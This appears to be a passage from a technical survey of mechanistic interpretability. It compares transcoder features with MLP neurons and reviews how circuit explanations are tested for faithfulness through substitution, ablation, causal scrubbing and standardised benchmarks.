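The last row comes from *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studies how models record, update and use facts about a user. Its prompts end partway through a fixed answer format, which often leaves few plausible next words. In one task, the model only chooses between adding, updating, deleting and doing nothing. The match is useful evidence for those prompts, but it doesn't show that the Qwen-3 transcoders are better than the CLT for 18L. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests open transcoders on a wider range of measures and describes the ones for Qwen-3 4B as weak.

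*CLT-Forge*, a library for training CLTs, has made them easier to obtain. Training one with 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B took 17 hours on a single machine with eight H100s. The manual work remains a bottleneck. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* tries to reduce it by grouping features according to how they respond to related prompts. On two circuits about capital cities, the resulting subgraphs had an average replacement score of 0.53 and a completeness of 0.83.

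Hanna and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to combine graphs for many prompts into one account of a task. Mao and colleagues simply built 200 graphs per task and counted which features recurred. They removed the ten most common features on prompts they had held back. For recording facts in Qwen-3 4B, this changed the probability of the model's chosen word by 0.70 more than removing ten random active features from the same layers. The recurring features matter beyond the prompts used to find them, but removing ten at once doesn't test the edges between them.

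## Comparing learned features with the layer's own neurons

A transcoder takes compute to train and only approximates the layer, whose own neurons reproduce it exactly without extra training. A learned dictionary is therefore worth training only if its explanations are shorter, clearer or more accurate than those built from neurons. Researchers have seldom tested this. Arora and colleagues point out that recent circuit studies haven't used neuron activations as a baseline, and that Ameisen and colleagues tried only neurons above an activation threshold.

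### Setting up a fair comparison

Some of the evidence against neurons came from studying the wrong units. For example, many of the "neurons" that Marks and colleagues compared with SAE features were coordinates of a layer's output rather than its hidden units. Hidden units are natural parts of the computation because the activation function acts on each one separately, and there is no comparable reason to treat the output coordinates as units.

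Gated neurons need a further adjustment because their activations can be positive or negative. The gated neuron described earlier has a gate that reads along (1, 1) and an up-projection that reads along (1, −1). SiLU(z) is close to z when z is large, so when the gate's sum is large, the activation is roughly

$$(x_1 + x_2)(x_1 - x_2) = x_1^2 - x_2^2$$

The activation is strongly positive when the first input is large and strongly negative when the second is. Someone who looks at examples of both kinds together would call the neuron polysemantic. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski count it as two units. The positive unit reads along the sum of the two directions, (2, 0), and adds the neuron's writing direction. The negative unit reads along their difference, (0, 2), and subtracts that writing direction.

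The neurons and learned features being compared should also be equally sparse. Nearly every gated neuron is slightly active on every token, while a transcoder may have only 50 active features. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore keep the 50 or so neurons with the largest activations in a layer and set the rest to zero. They rank the neurons instead of using a fixed threshold because typical activations grow about tenfold from the early to the late layers of Qwen 3 models.

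Even then, the transcoder has more units available. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons per layer, or 20,480 units after splitting by sign, while its public transcoders have 262,000 features.

### Sparse circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues repeated the subject-verb agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B, using hidden activations instead of output coordinates. This change alone made the neuron circuits about a hundred times smaller. SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller when integrated gradients selected the units, but with RelP the two kinds of circuit were about the same size. About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb.

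Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to preserve 80% of the model's performance. A small set of neurons can therefore still have far too many connections for a person to examine.

They also studied the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which Anthropic had explained with a cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method found 257 important neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. From these they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups in the Haiku study. Scaling the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name capitals of other states.

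One "say a capital" neuron had a consistent effect across 50 such questions, and changing its activation alone could switch the model's answer from the capital to the state in most of them. This is strong evidence that single neurons can have readable roles. It is weaker evidence about the whole circuit, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly for their readable descriptions and left out 234 others.

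The comparison on subject-verb agreement used SAEs, not transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders directly.

### Better predictions from a worse reconstruction

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured each stand-in's FVU and KL divergence. The KL divergence measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the stand-in replaces the layers, and it is 0 if they don't change.

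Simply deleting the weaker neurons worked badly. In Gemma 3 4B, the FVU was above 1, so the pruned layers were worse than a constant prediction. The likely reason is that this model normalises each MLP layer's output, which makes the result sensitive to its overall size. Shabalin and Piotrowski corrected for this with a trained linear map:

$$\hat{y} = W\,y_{pruned} + b$$

With this correction, the pruned neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but still a much higher FVU. The pattern also held in other models. Because the map is linear, it changes what each neuron writes but not when it is active.

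Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour. Adding more terms to the correction lowered the FVU without improving the KL divergence, which supports this conclusion. But part of the neurons' advantage may come from the correction, which was trained partly to minimise KL divergence. A stricter comparison would give the transcoders the same extra training.

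### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Many transcoder features are close copies of neurons, as Chalnev saw in a small model in 2024. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a *neuron feature* if its reading and writing directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In most of the 13 open transcoders they examined, these features form a distinct cluster.

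Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but are active much more often than other features. In the later half of Gemma 3 4B, they make up 7% of one transcoder's features and 53% of its activations. With the looser threshold, neuron features' share of activations two-thirds of the way through the model rises from 58% in Gemma 3 1B to 83% in Gemma 3 27B.

With the stricter threshold, and averaging over the later half of each model, they account for over half of activations in seven of the 13 transcoders. The share ranges from 14% to 59%, so the common summary that they account for over half of activations in late layers isn't true of every transcoder.

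A feature whose writing direction closely matches a neuron's usually behaves like that neuron. In a sample of such features, the neuron's activation predicted whether the feature was active with a median AUC of 0.977. The AUC was below 0.7 for 29% of the sample, and these were mostly features whose *reading* directions differed from the neuron's. The features are also more selective than their matching neurons. In one layer, the typical feature was active about a third as often as its neuron.

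Neuron features also account for most of the agreement between the transcoder's computation and the layer's. In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 with the layer's. The similarity was about the same with neuron features alone, and about 0.05 with all the other features together.

Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. In a transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write in the same directions as those neurons, 63 of them closely aligned with single neurons. Removing all 87 cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, while removing only the 63 cut it to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat them as artefacts of incomplete training. However, accuracy fell much further when the 24 were removed along with the 63,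 which suggests that they might act as a backup, like the second route in the two-pathway model.

### Agreement between training runs

If two training runs on the same data produce different features, the features depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that SAEs trained from different random starting weights learn mostly different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the same test on transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, training pairs that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a feature as stable if the other transcoder in the pair had one with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in both directions.

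| Transcoder | Stable features | Neuron features | Features that are both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 32,000 features | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| TopK, 256,000 features | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| TopK, 1 million features | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |
| JumpReLU, 262,000 features | 67,000 | 13,000 | At most 13,000 |

In the smallest TopK transcoder, 78% of the stable features are neuron features. Making the dictionary about thirty times larger adds only 12,000 stable features. The largest dictionary therefore has about as many stable features as the layer has neurons after splitting by sign.

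The JumpReLU transcoder is a major exception, with at least 54,000 stable features that don't match any single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these features, which may describe real structure that involves several neurons. Most of the open transcoders in their study use JumpReLU, so their claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the layer is too strong.

Some of the disagreement between TopK runs comes from features that training barely changed. The reading directions of features that weren't neuron features had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting directions, compared with about 0 for neuron features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the reading directions near those of neurons, 92% of them ended up fairly close to a neuron, compared with 11% from random starts. Reconstruction was only slightly worse (FVU of 0.209, compared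 with 0.195). Very different reading directions can therefore work almost equally well, and the number of neuron features depends partly on where the reading directions start.

They also trained two SAEs on the same layer's output. About 83% of the neuron features in one reappeared in the other, compared with 1.2% of the remaining features.

An unstable feature can still be meaningful. Two runs might divide a continuous quantity, such as a character's position in a line of text, at different points. Both sets of features would then describe the same quantity, although few would match one to one.

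### What transcoders add

Transcoders have a clear advantage in detecting specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether units (neurons or transcoder features) in the first six layers could detect 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". The test texts included cases with only one of the two words. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron had an average AUC of 0.891, compared with 0.988 for the best single feature. With eight units, the scores were almost the same, at 0.991 for neurons and 0.996 for features.

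The high scores with eight neurons don't show that any one of them represents the pair. For each pair, the researchers took the best single unit and looked at the text that activated it most strongly. That text contained the pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for none of the neurons. The transcoder's advantage depends heavily on how it was trained. The figure was 21.7% for one Qwen 3 4B transcoder and 2.6% for another. The researchers are also unsure how much the model itself uses these features.

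By contrast, single neurons did at least as well as single transcoder features in all eight models tested on the 113 classification datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues used for SAEs. This is weak evidence for neurons, because Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with random decoder directions also do well at this kind of task.

Neurons are harder to interpret at lower activations. In another test, a language model saw ten passages that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then decided which unit a new passage activated. The model was about as accurate for neurons as for transcoder features when all the passages came from the top of the activation range, but noticeably less accurate for neurons when the passages came from the whole range.

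A transcoder can sometimes separate meanings that share a neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons are active in layer 22. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that look or sound like "red", such as "ted" and "teddy". One of the TopK transcoders has features that seem to respond only to "red". The writing direction of one of them is roughly a weighted sum of a few neurons' directions:

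$$0.68\,n_{red/transparent} + 0.38\,n_{colour} + \text{two smaller terms}$$

The sum has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature's writing direction, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. This is only one example, and other transcoders for the same layer didn't find a pure "red" feature. But it shows that a feature that is not a neuron feature can be built from neurons and be easier to interpret than any of them.

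Transcoders also have an advantage over neurons in early layers. In attribution graphs, neuron features make up at most a third of the nodes in the first third of the layers, and at least 38% in the last third. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic. For graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders also had higher replacement scores than neurons, although TopK transcoders didn't. The case for using a transcoder is therefore stronger when studying how a model recognises phrases in its early layers than when studying how it chooses an output in its late ones.

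### Goodfire's study of neurons

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neuron activations on each token raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

Tigges and colleagues also used a neuron's connections to judge whether it has one role. They traced which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output, then grouped its activations by these connections. Activations on two texts that seem unrelated can belong to the same group if the neuron has the same role in both. Most neurons had a single group or one group far more important than the rest. One exception is a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes.

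AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons to write descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because even an overly broad description can exclude nearly all random passages.

A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. The predicted values undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, where 100% is the most that such a replacement could undo. This is better evidence for the descriptions because the result depends on how strong each activation is and how it affects the model.

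### Cammarata's argument that networks are already clean

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata draws a much broader conclusion from related work at Goodfire. The essay's working hypothesis is that networks don't pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron to save space, and that researchers can study neurons directly instead of first training a dictionary to untangle them.

Much of the argument concerns InceptionV1, an image classifier used in early interpretability research. Cammarata and colleagues originally found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After later improvements to the architecture, with the model's size and training data unchanged, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata concludes that the original architecture had made them hard to interpret. The essay also reinterprets a famous circuit in which a car feature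 seemed to be spread over unrelated dog neurons. No later neuron in that network uses the combination, so the network can't be using it to store the car feature.

Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition, in which neurons come to respond to more cases, each related to earlier ones. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

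For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron signs (each the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. They aren't directly comparable with the median score of 0 that Bricken and colleagues reported for neurons in 2023, because the models and standards differ.

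### Replies and related work

The most direct check so far concerns sparsity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That is an average of roughly 4,600 neurons per token in each of the largest model's 62 layers. A list of 50 strong neurons may be readable, but it leaves out most of the neurons needed to stay within that loss limit.

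The Goodfire figure also left out the shared expert, a part of each layer that processes every token. With it included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorts tokens among experts. The post by inneratom-ai doesn't test whether this holds for Goodfire's model.

The reply *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises the question of which prompts the results cover. Researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A neuron may have one role on ordinary text and another on the rare inputs that matter most for this purpose.

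Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which needs more compression, but not among the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. On this view, neurons could be good units even though the directions they read and write overlap.

Whether a neuron seems to have one role also depends on whether one looks at its inputs or its outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that promotes the name "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated but the output is the same, and the neuron's automatic description doesn't mention John. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated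 concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Shone and Dunlap also studied how models recall facts. Disrupting recall of a fact usually requires interfering with many neurons, and these tend to represent concepts related to the fact. Recall can therefore be interpretable even when it depends on many neurons.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons steer models' behaviour about as well as trained methods do. In their tests, neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

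## Measuring faithfulness by substitution and ablation

Researchers can test an explanation, whether it uses transcoder features or neurons, by changing the model's activations and measuring the effect on its predictions. They can replace the layer with an approximation, keep only the proposed circuit, or remove only that circuit. The most demanding test, causal scrubbing, swaps every activation that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right.

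### Substituting the stand-in

The simplest measure of faithfulness is how much the model's loss rises when the stand-in's output replaces the original activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs raised the loss of nine models by 0.08 to 0.24 nats. A large part of this increase can come from one badly reconstructed direction. Restoring the direction in which the activations vary most reduced the increase by 44% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by at most 11% for the other models.

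The increase is hard to judge on its own, because some layers matter more than others. Many studies report *loss recovered* instead, which compares the stand-in with deleting the output altogether:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{deleted} - L_{stand\text{-}in}}{L_{deleted} - L_{original}}$$

As *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out, a stand-in that always outputs zero scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. Nabeshima's reply to *Sparse MLP Distillation* gives the figures for a four-layer TinyStories model with an original loss of 1.13:

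| Layer | Loss with the layer deleted | Loss with the sparse student | Increase over 1.13 | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.72 | 1.24 | 0.11 | 96% |
| 1 | 1.84 | 1.18 | 0.05 | 93% |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.21 | 0.08 | 81% |
| 3 | 2.07 | 1.26 | 0.13 | 86% |

The student for layer 0 has the best loss-recovered score and the student for layer 2 has the worst, but substituting the layer 0 student raises the loss more, by 0.11 compared with 0.08. The score is relative to the increase from deleting the layer, which is 2.59 for layer 0 and 0.43 for layer 2. The students' increases are therefore 4% and 19% of the deletion increases. Loss recovered works for comparing two replacements for the same layer, but comparing different layers also requires the loss increases themselves.

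Gao and colleagues object to the zero baseline for another reason. Their SAE with 16 million features scored 98.2%, but they think it is more natural to measure how much pretraining compute a model would need to reach the same loss.

Loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, so it can miss changes in the model's predictions. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 in two places, and the stand-in changes these to 0.8 and 0.3125. The average loss is 0.69 either way, because the gain in one place cancels the loss in the other. The KL divergence compares the whole distributions, $p$ from the original model and $q$ from the altered one:

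$$KL(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

If there are only two possible tokens, the average KL divergence in this example is about 0.15 instead of 0. Studies don't all compute KL divergence the same way; Mao and colleagues, for instance, used only the 100 largest logits.

Many studies also report how often the two models agree on the most likely token. This measure is easy to understand, but it misses large changes in probability that leave the top token the same, and it counts a tiny change as a disagreement if it switches the top token.

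When researchers replace every MLP layer at once, they must also decide what input each stand-in receives. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three tests. In a clean-input test, each stand-in receives the residual stream that the original model computed. In an error-propagating test, it receives a stream that already contains the errors of earlier stand-ins. A single-layer test replaces one layer at a time. Stand-ins that copied each layer's computation exactly would score about the same on all three tests, so a large gap between the scores suggests that the stand-ins compute something different.

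A good substitution score is also weaker evidence than it looks. *SAEBench* (2025) calls good reconstruction at a given sparsity necessary but not sufficient. Korznikov and colleagues substituted their partly random SAEs into the model and measured loss and KL divergence. The SAEs with a frozen encoder or decoder did only modestly worse than trained SAEs, and the soft-frozen ones did about as well as trained SAEs, sometimes better.

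### Rewriting a layer in plain English

Substituting a transcoder for an MLP layer doesn't test the written descriptions of the transcoder's features, which are what people read. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) also tested the descriptions by removing the transcoder's encoder and predicting every feature's activation from its description.

Paulo and Belrose trained a skip transcoder on the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. It had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active on each token, and an automated pipeline generated a one-sentence description of each feature. They prompted Llama 3 8B Instruct with a description and a passage to rate from 0 to 10 how strongly the feature should be active on the last token. The predicted activation was the average rating, weighted by the probability that Llama assigned to each number. For each passage,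 they kept the 32 largest predictions and fed them to the transcoder's decoder, whose output replaced the MLP's. Doing this for 10,000 passages took about 328 million predictions.

Llama predicted high activations far too often, so its predictions were corrected with quantile normalisation, which keeps each feature's predictions in the same order but changes their values to match the distribution of the feature's real activations. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand, only about the highest thousandth of its predictions stay above zero.

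The transcoder with its real activations raised the model's loss to that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on 25% of the data. With predicted activations, the loss matched that of a checkpoint trained on 10% to 15% of the data. This was only slightly better than setting the output to zero. Without the correction, the model performed as if it had barely been trained. An SAE on the residual stream gave similar results.

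The main problem was false positives. On average, the predictions correctly identified about 80% of inactive features as inactive. With 32,768 features, only 32 of which are active, more than 6,500 are therefore wrongly predicted to be active. Even if 99% of inactive features were identified correctly, there would be over 300 false positives. The correction removes most of the false positives, but also many correct predictions.

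This is strong evidence that short descriptions, as Llama 3 8B applied them, can't replace the layer. It is weaker evidence about the descriptions themselves, because the simulator could apply a good description badly. Paulo and Belrose mainly blame the descriptions for not being specific enough, and they found that descriptions with higher detection scores gave more accurate predictions. But a language model also carries out the detection test, so this finding doesn't separate poor descriptions from poor simulation. The simulator was clearly part of the problem, since its ratings were so badly calibrated. When the correction matched the real distribution more closely, the rewritten model did better than one with the output deleted. Giving the same descriptions to a stronger simulator would help show how much each contributed to the failure.

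The same decoder did better with the real activations, so the experiment doesn't show that the transcoder's features are wrong. The result is also consistent with Goodfire's more encouraging one with neurons, because that test replaced only strong activations and so avoided most of the false positives that caused the poor performance here.

### What to put in place of an ablated part

Loss recovered treats zero as the absence of information, but a unit's activation may never be zero in normal use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for this reason and lists several alternatives:

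| Ablation | Replacement value | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything, including what is the same on every prompt |
| Mean | The unit's average over a set of prompts | What varies between those prompts |
| Resample | The unit's value on another prompt | What is specific to this prompt, while keeping a realistic value |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest loss | What varies, with as little other damage as possible |

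The choice of ablation method can determine which connections belong to a circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One connection carries each character's position to an attention head. Resampling leaves this information intact, because positions are the same for every text, so the connection seems unnecessary. The same connection seems essential under zero ablation, which destroys the information.

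Zero ablation and mean ablation can give different answers that are both right, because they test different claims about the circuit. For the indirect-object task, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if the circuit only has to choose the right name.

A single ablation can also remove too much or too little of the relevant signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different methods on one scale. They pair each prompt with a counterpart that has the opposite answer, such as a true and a false version of a statement. If a unit's activation is $a$ on the prompt and $a'$ on the counterpart, a replacement value $v$ has the dose

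$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

The original activation has a dose of 1, the activation on the counterpart statement has a dose of −1, and the midpoint between them has a dose of 0. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Replacing the 6 with zero gives a dose of −2, which puts the neuron well below its value on the false statement. If the neuron's average over the dataset is 5, mean ablation gives a dose of 0.5, which leaves half of the signal in place.

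Ahmad and colleagues used this scale to study self-repair, where other parts of a model seem to compensate for an ablated one. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the model's preference between "true" and "false". Of 81 later units, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the dose, and 52 of those opposed the neurons. These 52 were therefore already opposing the neurons before the ablation, and their opposition weakened as the neurons' signal did. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights relate to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other units.

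Ablating one unit at a time is a poor way to find backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests this on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Ranking attention heads by the effect of ablating each alone identified the backup heads with an AUC of 0.60 under zero ablation and 0.75 under mean ablation. Ranking them by ablating heads in combination gave an AUC of at least 0.94 with every replacement value tested.

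### Keeping only the circuit, or removing it

To test a circuit $C$ in a model $M$, Arora and colleagues compute two scores, both with mean ablation:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is a measure of the behaviour, such as the difference between two logits. $m(C)$ is its value when everything outside the circuit is ablated, $m(M \setminus C)$ is its value when only the circuit is ablated, and $m(\emptyset)$ is its value when everything is ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If $m$ is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything ablated, 3.2 for the circuit alone and 1 without the circuit, then faithfulness is 0.8 and completeness is 0.25.

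A set of attention heads can do well on one score and badly on the other. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) describes such a set in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The model kept 70% of its accuracy when the researchers zeroed all the other heads, but removing the set instead lowered accuracy by less than 6%. The model must have had other ways to do the task, or some of the other heads must have been interfering with it.

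A faithfulness score above 1 isn't better than a score of 1. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a circuit for one kind of ambiguous sentence in Pythia-70M scored 3.48, so its preference between two continuations was far stronger than the full model's. Including more features moved the score towards 1, though not steadily. Using KL divergence avoids scores above 1. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses $1 - KL/KL_{cut}$, where $KL_{cut}$ is the divergence with every connection cut.

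A faithfulness score also depends on which parts of the model the test leaves intact. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests a circuit of MLP neurons while leaving all attention heads and the first 16 MLP layers intact, but its baseline ablates those parts too. A circuit with no neurons could therefore score above 0 because of the intact heads and layers.

Comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size is a useful test, but an easy one to pass. Khadka's circuit for gendered pronouns in GPT-2 small scored 0.997 with 628 of about 32,000 connections, while a random set of the same size preserved none of the behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits beat all 100 random circuits it was compared with.

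### Causal scrubbing

Keeping or removing a circuit tests which parts matter, but not what each part represents. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests both. The researcher draws a simple diagram of the computation and matches each step to a part of the model. The method then swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the diagram implies the swap should make no difference.

For example, suppose a model receives three numbers and decides whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results and part C plays no role. If the input is (5, 6, 7), the hypothesis permits these swaps:

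- C's activation can come from any input.
- A's activation can come from the input (8, 0, 4), because its first number is also greater than 3.
- When the model computes A, the second and third numbers can come from any input, because A should depend only on the first.

The algorithm starts at the output, works back along every path and makes all the permitted swaps at once, choosing the other inputs at random. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that this changes every connection in the network, including those inside the circuit. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should stay about the same.

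Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. A score of 100% means the loss didn't change, and 0% means it matched the loss with shuffled labels. A hypothesis about which heads matter and what two of them compute scored 88%. Adding a claim about how the third head works lowered the score to 72%, because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps. In a two-layer language model, the standard account of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, scored only 35%. The score rose to 86% after the researchers added more paths to the account, for example by letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

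The same method can test a transcoder. In the discussion of the method, one of the researchers explains that an MLP layer can always be rewritten as an approximation plus its error:

$$MLP(x) = TC(x) + \bigl[MLP(x) - TC(x)\bigr]$$

One can test whether the error is irrelevant by keeping $TC(x)$ and replacing the error with one from another input. Ordinary substitution deletes the error, and the local replacement model behind an attribution graph keeps it, so only the swap tests whether the error carries information about this particular input. A stricter test would also swap a feature's activation between texts that fit the feature's description equally well.

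Causal scrubbing becomes impractical for complicated hypotheses because the number of paths grows exponentially, as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) explains. It also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and it can give a high score to an incomplete explanation, such as one that leaves out a part working against the behaviour.

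A member of the Redwood team later wrote that they no longer knew what a score of 20% or 50% meant. The low scores were part of why the team gave up interpretability research. The same researcher suspects that few others adopted the method because it makes explanations look bad, and thinks the explanations look bad because they are unimpressive. Another researcher replied that published explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

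### One circuit, many scores

Even a simple keep-only test requires the researcher to make many choices. Miller and colleagues list six, including the replacement value, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, and whether to ablate at every token. They compared seven earlier circuit studies, and no two had made all the same choices.

They then retested the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which had scored 87% under Wang and colleagues' original method. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token also lowered the scores. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised them. Across the combinations, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

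The score also depends on whether we average before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 1.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.75 out of 2.5, or 70%. Computing the percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 150%, which average to 100%, so a circuit can match the model on average without matching it on any prompt. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

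In August 2026, Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked how much such choices change the conclusion as well as the score. The study uses the same model and task and varies seven choices:

- the objective for finding circuits
- the type of ablation
- the source of the altered prompts
- the metric
- the size threshold
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed

Mahale converted each circuit into a short claim about its size and whether it was in early, middle or late layers. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The claims differed in 73% of pairs, and the typical pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The most common claim was a large circuit in early layers, and the second most common was a small circuit in late layers.

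Using the same metric throughout reduced the disagreement to 59%, and using the same type of ablation reduced it only to 70%. But the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and circuits that differ so much in size are likely to get different descriptions. Among circuits of the same size, the claims differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits. The 27% figure is a fairer measure of the problem, though it is still high.

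*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that different circuits can implement the same computation, in which case the disagreement would matter less. But Mahale checked which prompts each circuit answered correctly and found almost no agreement between circuits beyond chance. The study covers only one model and one task, so the rate could be quite different for others.

### A benchmark with fixed choices

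One response is for everyone to make the same choices. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark with standard models, tasks and pairs of prompts. It evaluates every circuit by resampling from the paired prompt. To avoid depending on one size threshold, it measures faithfulness $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and combines the results in two ways:

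$$CPR = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad CMD = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the connections. CPR is higher for circuits that perform the task well, while CMD measures how far their performance is from the model's in either direction. If one method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.3 at every size and another's had 0.7, their CPRs would be 1.3 and 0.7, but both would have a CMD of 0.3. CMD is the better measure for explaining how a model works, because a circuit that outperforms the model has left out something the model does.

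Random circuits had a CMD of about 0.7 in the language models. The best method overall, which scores connections with integrated gradients, had CMDs between 0.00 and 0.22. Measuring each connection's effect exactly, by patching it, was not always better. It gave 0.02 for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they used fewer examples for the slower method, or because the effects of removing single connections don't predict the effect of removing many together.

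The type of ablation made a large difference here too. On the same task in GPT-2, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it used paired prompts to find the circuit and 0.29 when it used averages. This doesn't show that paired prompts find the true mechanism more often, because the benchmark also uses paired prompts to evaluate circuits. Using a fixed protocol makes methods comparable, but the choice of protocol still has to be justified.

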